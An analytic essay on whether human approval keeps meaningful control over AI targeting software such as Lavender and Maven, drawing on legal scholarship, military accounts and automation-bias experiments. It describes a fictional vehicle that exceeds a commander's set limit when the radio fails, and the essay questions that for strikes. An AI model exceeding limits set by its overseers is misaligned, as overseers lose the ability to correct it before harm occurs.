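If the software were almost always right, much of Sharkey's case would no longer apply, since accepting its suggestions would seldom kill the wrong person. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky make an argument that would still hold. Their main subject is autonomous weapons. They take no position on whether such weapons will outperform soldiers, but they object to them even on the assumption, accepted for the sake of argument, that the weapons may be more precise and better at following the law.

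The law of war permits soldiers to use force against legitimate targets but does not require them to. A sniper with an enemy conscript in his sights may lawfully shoot him or leave him alone. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that this freedom to refrain is fundamental to human dignity and to preserving some humanity in war. Autonomous weapons lack this freedom and, they argue, would systematically apply force "to the full extent legally authorized". A weapon could therefore comply with the law of war and still conflict with its humanitarian spirit.

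A commander could program restraint into the weapon, instructing it to ignore lone soldiers or to hold fire at half the civilian harm that lawyers would accept. That would be a good answer to the worry that machines will always use all the force the law allows. It would not fully answer the point about choice, because the person who wrote the rule spared a category of people without looking at a particular conscript and deciding to let him live. Whether anything is lost depends on one's ethics, and someone who cares only about how many people survive will say no.

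Shany and Shereshevsky extend their inquiry to targeting software, and note critics' concern that undue deference to its recommendations undermines nominally human control. Their premises can be read in two ways when an officer has a choice but never exercises it. If dignity requires only that somebody *could* refrain, B. met that requirement because he could reject any name, but he did not if it requires somebody to consider refraining. The stricter reading suits their argument better, because they describe exercising choice as a component of dignity and value it for letting people give more protection than the law demands. An officer can't show mercy to someone he has not thought about, and B. reportedly listened for a male voice, which gave him no information that might have led him to hold back.

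Even the stricter reading of the argument is satisfied if an officer reads the file, sees that the suspect is 19 and lives with his parents, and approves the strike anyway, because he has made a choice. Others may still object to what he did. Meeting this standard also doesn't ensure that the file describes the right man. The argument explains why someone should look at each case, but how thoroughly they need to look depends on how often the nominations are wrong and how well people notice the errors, which brings the question back to Sharkey.

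### The commission hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio's opening sentence attributes the warning to the witnesses as a group, which doesn't establish that all five agreed or that those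 who did favoured the same remedy.

Two of the organisations represented had already taken stronger positions. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published the same month with other signatories, urged companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Both demands go well beyond the warning Oliverio reported, which an army might try to address by giving its reviewers more time.

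Other critics fall between those positions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that automation bias and short decision windows together turn supervision into rubber-stamping. But it accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy, because no human team can process information at a machine's scale and speed. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also worry that people nominally in control will trust the software too much. They cite Lavender, so their article adds support for the critics' position but not separate evidence.

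### Soldiers have always relied on intelligence they could not check

Defenders of the software can reply that critics hold it to a standard no army has ever met. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from before such software was in wide use. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

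Ramos could not have checked any of those reports himself, yet it would be strange to say he did not make the decision. So relying on others can't be enough to make an approval passive. The case also counts against the more demanding versions of the critics' view. Sharkey's conditions for control include full awareness of the target area at the moment of attack. Ramos did not have that awareness, and few commanders under fire ever will.

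Critics can still point to differences between the two cases. Ramos compared reports from several sources. He knew the men and could ask a sniper how sure he was, whereas B. had a name from a program and, by his account, did not examine why it was there. Ramos was also deciding on one engagement with an enemy who seemed to be approaching. A flaw in a scoring program can recur across thousands of nominations, many of them for strikes on people at home, where there may be time to look again. But human sources can also agree and be wrong. The intercepts may have primed everyone on that ridge to see an enemy, which would be consistent with Sharkey's account of automatic thinking.

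Ramos argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, but he also thinks software might have helped him by flagging contradictions between his sources. Flagged contradictions give an officer a reason to stop and think, whereas a finished nomination makes it easier to go ahead without doing so.

### Discretion can be cruel as well as merciful

The second objection, which applies mainly to Shany and Shereshevsky, is that a person who is free to spare the conscript may also be vengeful, frightened or prejudiced. Soldiers have committed atrocities that a machine bound by the law would not commit. Shany and Shereshevsky cite the legal scholars Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who suggest that the debate on autonomous weapons tends to downplay human limitations.

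Part of the answer is that they defend only the freedom to use less force than the law allows. Requiring approval could build that limit into the procedure. If an officer can remove names from the program's list but can't add any, he can use his discretion to spare people but not to kill anyone the program didn't nominate. His decisions might still be unfair, for instance if he spares only those who remind him of his own family, and a wrongful refusal may leave his own side exposed to attack.

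The officers in Gaza reportedly had wider powers than that. By their accounts, people added names to the tracking system, lowered the threshold when targets ran short and set the ceilings on civilian deaths. If those accounts are right, people used their discretion to make the bombing harsher at several points before a name reached B., and a conscientious reviewer in his place would have been working against his superiors' policy.

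## The view that a brief human check can be enough

Officials who defend targeting software say that people still make the decisions rather than rubber-stamping them, and make them better because a machine has already done the slow work of gathering evidence. Some writers on autonomous weapons distrust hurried reviewers as much as Sharkey does but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if people judge badly under pressure, safety has to come from testing the system before anyone uses it. Either argument can justify a short review, though the officials rely on the reviewer's judgement and the advocates of testing try not to.

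### Software that prepares the decision

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the official case to a House Armed Services subcommittee in May, in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies that might signal a threat. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software scan the video and alert analysts to anything of interest. Good detection was not enough while analysts had to switch between eight disconnected screens. Engineers therefore joined military units, studied how people there made decisions, and built what Stanley calls tools that "amplify human judgment". The resulting Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who oversaw that campaign, said in a video quoted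 by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The strongest argument for this view is that human attention is limited. An analyst in the fifteenth hour of a shift may be looking at the screen without taking much in. If software finds the ten minutes of video that matter, a rested officer can study them closely, and that short review may use better evidence than a long one did before. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) recounts a raid in which the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

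Software can also look for reasons not to strike. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study from the American research organisation CNA, proposes programs that warn operators when someone walks into the target area or when they have started tracking the wrong vehicle. Such programs could also flag a red cross on a roof, or extra cars that have parked outside a building since the staff estimated civilian harm. Palantir, the main developer of the Maven Smart System, has demonstrated a tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. A warning about a nearby school may improve an officer's decision more than several extra minutes of review would.

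Stanley offered less evidence than this argument needs. In his statement, he described software as "often" more accurate than an analyst working alone, but his figures, for targets struck and time saved, measure speed rather than accuracy. In Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*, Representative Jacobs asked which policy keeps people responsible when software influences a decision before any weapon is involved. Stanley pointed to general rules on lethal force that predate AI and said his office viewed AI like any other technology. He added that AI and humans each make mistakes on their own, and that combining them should make decisions faster and better. This is a reasonable hypothesis that the Pentagon is well placed to test.

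Whether a brief check is enough depends largely on what an army does with the time it saves. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also said that people's ability to cross-check was eroding. If an army strikes five times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

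### A search tool that became a check

Elliott's reconciliation of the Gaza accounts explains how an army could sincerely believe the official argument and still end up with B.'s 20-second checks. He thinks Lavender is a visual layer, perhaps a map or a diagram of contacts, which a program fills with profiles that match set criteria. He thinks the Gospel does something similar for places, suggesting a building when report after report on a militant mentions it. He compares the tools to a specialised search engine and doesn't think they are necessarily immoral, provided that enough analysts investigate each result. He cites the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that this happens. They say the tools do only "very preliminary" work before senior intelligence officers and lawyers examine the recommendations, and Mimran says the reviewers send some of them back.

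Elliott hypothesizes that this second look largely disappeared in the first weeks of the war, as staff began to treat search results as already validated. He infers this from press reports and army announcements, without access to internal records, and calls it no more than plausible. If he is right, the tools were designed in a way that allowed human control, but people kept the decision only as long as someone did the analysis after the software had finished.

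Cox, the former military lawyer who disputed the article in its comments, argues that commanders and operators learn the law in training and routinely apply it without a lawyer, so the lack of a legal review does not prove that an attack was careless. But he also says that he took part in thousands of reviews, and that several times his concerns averted a strike that would have killed civilians. His experience suggests that a trained reviewer can catch errors that competent colleagues have missed. He doesn't say how long those reviews took, so we can't tell whether a brief one would have worked.

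### Testing the system before anyone uses it

Mary Cummings, whose missile experiment Sharkey cites against Level 3, flew fighters for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she calls meaningful human control ill-defined and "possibly a red herring". One of her examples is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the F-15 pilots, did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

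Cummings instead proposes *meaningful human certification*, in which a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. The manufacturer and the armed forces must separately prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for fixed, well-mapped buildings. For moving or unexpected targets, a weapon would have to be significantly better than people at recognising the target, reacting to surprises and respecting the rules of engagement. In 2019 she judged that machine-learning vision did not meet this standard, and that engineers did not know how to predict when it would misidentify something. Vision models have improved since then, but a commander cannot tell from a better average score when the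 next mistake will come. If a system did meet the standard, she argues, armed forces would be obliged to use it.

The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that requiring a person to authorise each attack counts as human control, but objects that it gives up the advantage of autonomy, which is removing slower, error-prone human thinking from that stage. She looks for human judgement earlier, for instance in the limits that developers build into a weapon, or in a planner's decision to use it in an empty desert but not in a city. She also doubts that the final approval reflects a stable judgement. An operator told that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may approve a strike, yet refuse the same strike if told there is a one-in-twenty chance of killing civilians.

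Trabucco's opening scenario fits poorly with her argument. A drone spots enemy forces in a vehicle that will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and it requests permission to fire. While the operator is still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco reasonably uses the case to direct attention to the designers and planners, but a strict approval rule would have blocked that shot unless the operator said yes.

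Both authors were writing about autonomous weapons, and Cummings's plan is hard to apply to software that nominates people. She has a person decide that a target is legitimate, and Lavender reportedly supplied names at that stage. By her argument, the pilot who releases the bomb would not have to judge the target, but B. would. In another of her examples, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb in 1999, killing three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away, and reviewers missed the error. More testing of the bomb would not have prevented the strike, because the bomb hit the coordinates people had entered.

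An army could also certify the program that nominates targets. The reported hand check of several hundred names from Lavender was a crude attempt at this. But a test is valid only for the conditions it was run in, so a serious scheme would require a new test whenever the army changed the threshold for nominating someone or the war displaced the people whose phones and addresses were in the data.

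### When the reviewer is less accurate than the software

An officer who judges targets independently can make the decisions less accurate. Suppose a program is right about 90% of the people it nominates, the figure reported for Lavender, and a hurried reviewer is right about 70% of the same people, an invented figure. Approving every nomination would make 90% of the decisions right, but a reviewer who always followed their own view would lower that to 70%.

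This comparison treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose the program nominates 900 fighters and 100 civilians. The table adds two reviewers who each judge 700 of these people correctly. One has separate evidence, such as an informant's report, and is right about 70% of the fighters and 70% of the civilians. The other has only the data the program used, so most of the civilians look suspicious again, and this reviewer recognizes just ten of them as civilians.

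| Reviewer | Fighters struck | Fighters missed | Civilians struck | Civilians spared | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Has separate evidence | 630 | 270 | 30 | 70 | 700 |
| Sees the same evidence | 690 | 210 | 90 | 10 | 700 |

The reviewer with separate evidence is right less often than the program but cuts the number of civilians struck from 100 to 30. This review also lets 270 fighters escape, nearly four for every civilian spared. Anyone who thinks that wrongly killing a civilian is at least four times as bad as missing a fighter should prefer this reviewer to passive approval. The reviewer who sees only the program's evidence is much harder to defend, because that review lets 21 fighters escape for each civilian spared and raises the civilian share of people struck from 10% with no review to 11.5%.

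People can also die because an army misses a fighter. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. But in 2010 Houston Cantwell, another retired general, decided not to bomb buildings in an Afghan town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy, because he feared for the civilians nearby. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. An army often gets a second chance at a fighter it has missed, but it cannot reverse a strike. The law also requires attackers to verify targets before they fire.

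A better procedure uses both the program's and the reviewer's judgements. The reviewer with separate evidence disagrees with the program in 340 of the 1,000 cases. Suppose the staff investigate only those cases at length and get nine in ten right, among both fighters and civilians. They then strike 873 fighters and 37 civilians and make 936 correct decisions, more than either the program or the reviewer makes alone. A brief check can therefore be enough for most nominations if the reviewer has separate evidence (B. reportedly had a recording of a voice) and a refusal leads to a proper investigation.

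### The missing error rate

To show that software with a brief human check is an improvement, defenders of this approach need to know how often people choose the wrong target without the software. An army could sample targets that its staff had approved without it, establish what each one really was, and publish the share that were wrong, but none appears to have done so.

The published figures describe known cases of harm and don't include the total number of strikes, so they can't give an error rate for human targeting. CNA, Lewis and Ilachinski's organisation, has analysed about 2,000 incidents in which civilians came to harm. Lewis and Ilachinski report that about half of those in Afghanistan involved misidentification, meaning that troops attacked civilians whom they took for the enemy. This is strong evidence that human targeting goes wrong. CNA also helped the international force in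 Afghanistan monitor the share of strikes that harmed civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski say that this share fell but don't give it, and it would in any case combine mistaken targets with bystanders near real ones.

In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) examined more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria. They cite a New York Times finding that misidentification played a part in 4% of the cases the military accepted as credible, but was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the sites Times reporters visited. The two sets of cases differ, but the gap is a reason to doubt the military's explanations of what went wrong.

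Even the raw counts of strikes and civilian deaths are unreliable. Small Wars Journal notes that the public US database of airstrikes omitted at least 456 in Afghanistan in 2016. The Intercept (2021) found that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for 50 civilian deaths in 11 airstrikes, most of which its allies had carried out. A 2018 study quoted by Defense Daily says that the US method for estimating civilian harm had "never been calibrated with real world data".

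One direct comparison of people and software has become public, and it favours people. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software did even worse away from deserts. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and recognising a tank is easier than judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. But with these figures the earlier calculation gives the opposite result, and a reviewer who always follows their own view raises accuracy from 60% to 84%.

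The United States now has fewer people who could produce the missing figure. Crootof (2026) recounts in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the country had hired about 166 staff to work on reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon has since eliminated their positions.

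## The view that control lies with the commanders who set the rules

Cutting those posts was a decision about how carefully the United States would choose its targets, and it did not depend on any officer who approves strikes. Some writers think that most human control lies in such decisions. In their view, to ask whether an officer like B. really decides is to ask about the wrong person, because his superiors have already settled whom the army may strike, on what evidence, and with how much harm to civilians.

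### No one person held all the control

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) makes the fullest case for this view. Ekelhof, who described the F-16 pilot's mission, attended targeting courses and wargames and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. The Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research.

Her argument starts with what happens before anyone picks a weapon. NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores, before the targeting cycle begins. Analysts then work out how the enemy's systems fit together and where they are weak, which can take months. Staff from several commands review each candidate target more than once before the commander's board considers it. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90% of targeting work. Many people therefore help select a target,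 and most of them never handle a weapon.

So the pilot never had full control, with or without AI. If human control required the last person in the chain to gather the evidence and weigh the law, routine air strikes would have lacked it long before Lavender. In the ICRC post, Ekelhof describes the actual arrangement as *distributed control*. Different people make critical decisions at different stages, and no single moment, such as the press of a switch, is when the whole decision is made.

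Finally, Ekelhof argues, like Schwarz, that software can steer a decision by selecting and labelling what people see, and that this can do as much to determine who dies as an autonomous weapon can. Each decision also limits the choices of people further down the chain. Ekelhof therefore wants diplomats to discuss autonomous *targeting*, and in 2018 she foresaw programs that suggest specific targets for a person to approve.

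CNA (2018) supports her view of where safeguards belong. It examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that a "narrow, trigger-pull approach" would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a safety net that also covers policy, testing and the rest of the targeting process.

Ekelhof's complaint that the older idea concerns only the operator is partly unfair. Article 36's original requirements, as quoted in Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, also covered "others responsible for attack planning". Article 36 goes further than Ekelhof by applying these requirements to every individual attack.

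Distributed control also helps B. less than it helps the pilot. The pilot can rely on colleagues who have examined the compound, but B. was the colleague who was supposed to examine the people Lavender nominated. Spreading control over ten people works only if each does a share, and a long chain makes it easy to assume that someone else has done the checking. Ekelhof warns that careless use of such software could lead to an unacceptable loss of control, and that states may drop their self-imposed limits in a major war.

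### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, they propose that armies treat a capable machine much as they treat a junior officer. They trace the term "meaningful human command" to Devitt (2023), who asks in a paper with the same title whether people can authorise a machine's actions before the situation arises. Devitt models this on the directive a patient writes about future medical care.

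In military usage, command means setting the purpose, making the decisions and answering for the result, while control is the narrower task of making sure subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. Hepworth and colleagues would extend mission command to machines.

Under this proposal, commanders must state the purpose and desired result, set limits and an acceptable level of risk, specify when the machine has to report back, and monitor progress. They must also have trained with the machine, and the army must have tested and certified it for that kind of mission. The machine then decides how to carry out the order, and may split the task and pass parts of it to other machines. People stay accountable, but the checks come more from the whole unit and its procedures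 than from one operator.

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as requiring an operator who can watch the machine and intervene. They object to this requirement because an enemy can jam the link the operator depends on, and because waiting for the operator gives up the speed the army bought the machine for. They add that armies already assign responsibility through the chain of command.

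The points about jamming and speed are weak arguments against reviewing nominations. An analyst at headquarters does not need a radio link to a moving machine, and there is often time for an hour's review before a strike on a junior suspect who sleeps at home every night.

Hepworth and colleagues' worked example is a fictional rescue in which a self-driving vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of the three routes it offers, tells it to put concealment before speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as mission command working properly.

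That is a sensible outcome for an ambulance. For a strike, the limit might be a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, and a machine that exceeded it when the radio failed could kill people before the commander could object. The army could program the machine to stop whenever it reached a limit without radio contact, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming. Hepworth and colleagues cite this weakness as an objection to control. They also use this invented mission to support their judgement that machines can follow a commander's intent, a question that was answered "yes and no" in a 2020 assessment.

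An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also rejects the word "meaningful" but takes the opposite position, proposing "mindful" control based on deliberate and conscious judgement. A commander who delegates in advance is not deliberating about the individual strike, even if they deliberated carefully about the order.

### Who set the policy in Gaza

Critics of Israel's campaign also look past the reviewing officer, and blame his superiors. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch says that how the army uses the systems also matters, "and those are human decisions". The technology reporter Brian Merchant says AI gives armies "a rationale to be more violent". Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, says that relying on such systems gives the devastation a veneer of rationality. On this view, blaming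 the machine excuses the people who chose the thresholds, the casualty ceilings and the pace.

The order of events supports the critics. The Israeli news site Ynet, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, a senior command issued an order letting mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of places and on low-ranking operatives. Abraham's sources put the blanket approval of Lavender about two weeks later. An early analysis in Just Security says Israel dropped more bombs in the first six days than the American-led coalition dropped in any month of its war against the Islamic State. The looser rules and very heavy bombing therefore came before the reported change in how officers used Lavender, although the army already had the Gospel.

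The Times team interviewed more than 100 people, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law. Just Security also lists Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians as a possible reason for the death toll.

Software still helps explain the death toll, because total deaths equal the number of strikes multiplied by the deaths per strike. In a hypothetical example, an army makes 100 strikes that kill one civilian each. Looser rules alone raise the deaths per strike to five, for a total of 500. Faster software alone triples the number of strikes, for a total of 300. Both changes together produce 1,500 deaths. That is an increase of 1,400, of which the two separate increases account for 600 and the other 800 occur only when both changes are made. Israel had run short of targets in earlier wars,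 so looser rules would have had less effect without a new supply of nominated targets.

Policy does matter more in one respect, because senior officers could change the ceiling with an order. B. recalled that it fell and rose again during the war. Sparing those civilians would not have required a comparable change to the software. Human policy therefore better explains why the bombing was so permissive, while the software helps to explain how the army kept it up.

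A similar dispute followed the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026, which killed more than 150 people. Many critics blamed AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who instead blamed the people who had built and reviewed the target list. Kevin T. Baker, in an essay summarised by Longreads (2026), thinks that asking whether a chatbot picked the school obscures the larger human decision to shorten the steps between detecting something and destroying it.

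### Judging a whole class of strikes in advance

Suppose Israel's commanders did decide that officers need not examine each junior suspect. That would be a human decision about a procedure, made without knowing which men, houses and neighbours it would affect. The commanders might know the list's error rate, but not which names were wrong. They would still be in charge of the officers, but nobody would be checking each suspect.

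This gap matters because the treaty rule on proportionality, which Chatham House (2018) quotes, applies to *attacks*. An attacker therefore has to weigh the harm from an attack against the advantage of that attack, whereas a casualty ceiling limits only the harm.

A commander who judges three cases separately might accept up to six civilian deaths to stop a man who is about to fire rockets at a town, two to kill an ordinary fighter, and none to kill a part-time courier. (These numbers are invented, and the law supplies none.) A single ceiling of five would allow excessive harm in the attacks on the fighter and the courier. It would also forbid a strike on the man with the rockets if six civilians were expected to die, though she considers that strike justified. The only ceiling that prevents excessive harm in all three cases is zero, the limit for the least valuable target. By the same logic,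 the reported ceilings of 15 or 20 could ensure proportionate attacks only if killing the least important junior suspect justified that many civilian deaths.

A fixed threshold for certainty has a similar weakness. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues that, in practice, the certainty an attacker needs is not a single threshold. A score high enough for a strike on a trench may be too low for a strike on a flat where children sleep.

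Some defenders of Israel judge proportionality by the quality of the procedure. JCFA, an Israeli think tank, used this "administrative model" to defend an earlier operation in Gaza, arguing that commanders had asked the right questions, made checks and taken legal advice. But some of that advice concerned specific targets. According to Abraham's sources, nobody gave strikes on junior suspects such individual attention in the first weeks of the 2023 war, so the model would not obviously excuse those strikes.

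### When a general order is enough

The best reply is that a person can control particular events through a general decision if the relevant facts are the same in every case. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armies may sometimes use autonomous weapons that nobody oversees at the time. He says control can be meaningful if the system extends a human will. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies*, a legal dissertation, examines how field commanders could use existing targeting procedures to keep such attacks lawful.

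For example, a commander might know that a stretch of desert contains enemy tanks and no civilians, and authorise attacks on tanks there for the next hour. She has not looked at each tank, but the same facts make it lawful to attack any of them, so a separate look would rarely change her mind. It is reasonable to say that she controls those attacks.

Family homes differ too much for an order like that. The number of people inside can change overnight, and the suspect may have lent his phone to his brother. A defender of command can answer that the order should require officers to check for such things. It could require corroboration and a fresh count of the people in the house, set lower ceilings for less important targets, and send doubtful cases to a senior officer. This is a good answer, but following such an order would use up much of the time that passive approval saves, because somebody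 has to gather the facts for each house and notice when they don't fit the order.

The commander also has to check the order's effects once it is in force, for instance by having staff investigate a random sample of nominations every week. A single early test, like the reported hand check of Lavender, would not be enough.

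## What experiments show about deferring to machine advice

An order to send doubtful cases to a senior officer works only if somebody notices that a case is doubtful. Psychologists have studied for decades whether people notice when a machine is wrong, though mostly with students, pilots and doctors. Deference varies so much between tasks that an army could not use a single rate to predict how often its own people would defer.

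### Following bad advice and missing what the machine did not flag

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over about an hour, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map never did.

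The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The low miss rate without the aid shows that the events were easy to spot for anyone still looking, and that an hour of watching had not worn those students out. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm.

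A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong instruction. The aid gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by the gauges or the map, and the students followed 3.92 on average, or 65%. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. Yet the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

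In targeting, approving a strike on the flour warehouse because the program recommended it would be a commission error. An omission error would be striking a building next to a school because the software that flags schools missed this one. Software meant to protect civilians can therefore put them at risk if officers stop checking targets themselves.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An air force that compared only these totals would buy the aid without learning that its crews had become 13 times as likely to miss an event the aid did not announce. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, an AI Frontiers article by researchers who study AI in medicine, warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures.

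*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, found automation bias even in people doing a single task. Many researchers used to think it occurred only when people were doing several things at once, as Skitka's students were. The bias in single tasks typically appeared when people were making a diagnosis and the machine's answer was hard to check, and approving a nomination is a task of that kind. But few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a group working without the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the review's finding that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, people would be worse at catching the errors of better software, though there would be fewer errors to catch.

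### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with some features hidden. After they answered, most received a recommendation from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer.

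The results depended on how much people knew about AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Respondents with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the highest scores. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-day course on AI might make army officers more credulous.

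That reads too much into the curve. The rates include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so 25% is not a rate of automation bias. The top of the index also contains few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most respondents were close to guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65, or 53%, compared with 50% for chance. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

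People also deferred to human advisers, which gives some support to Ramos's defence of relying on others. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, respondents changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm. The algorithm had more influence only when the survey said the adviser was still in training.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 earlier respondents who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. To count only avoidable mistakes, they looked at the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide.

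| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, which predicts that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are about twice those in the table because the regression uses only trials in which the advice was wrong. The table appears to also include trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets made their 20 errors in about 258 trials, or 7.8%, and the public made its 143 errors in about 796, or 18.0%. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which probably explains the small differences that remain. The regression's rates are the better measure of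 how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the last row of the table. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, they "rejected" it in 229 of them, or 89%. But the cadets scored 77% in practice, and at that rate the correct advice would have contradicted their first answer in only about 60 trials. Most of the 229 rejections were probably cases where cadets already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, which the counts don't support.

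The finding on wrong advice is better supported. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 invited by the course director. However, the comparison may understate the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, because such advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets probably gave more right first answers.

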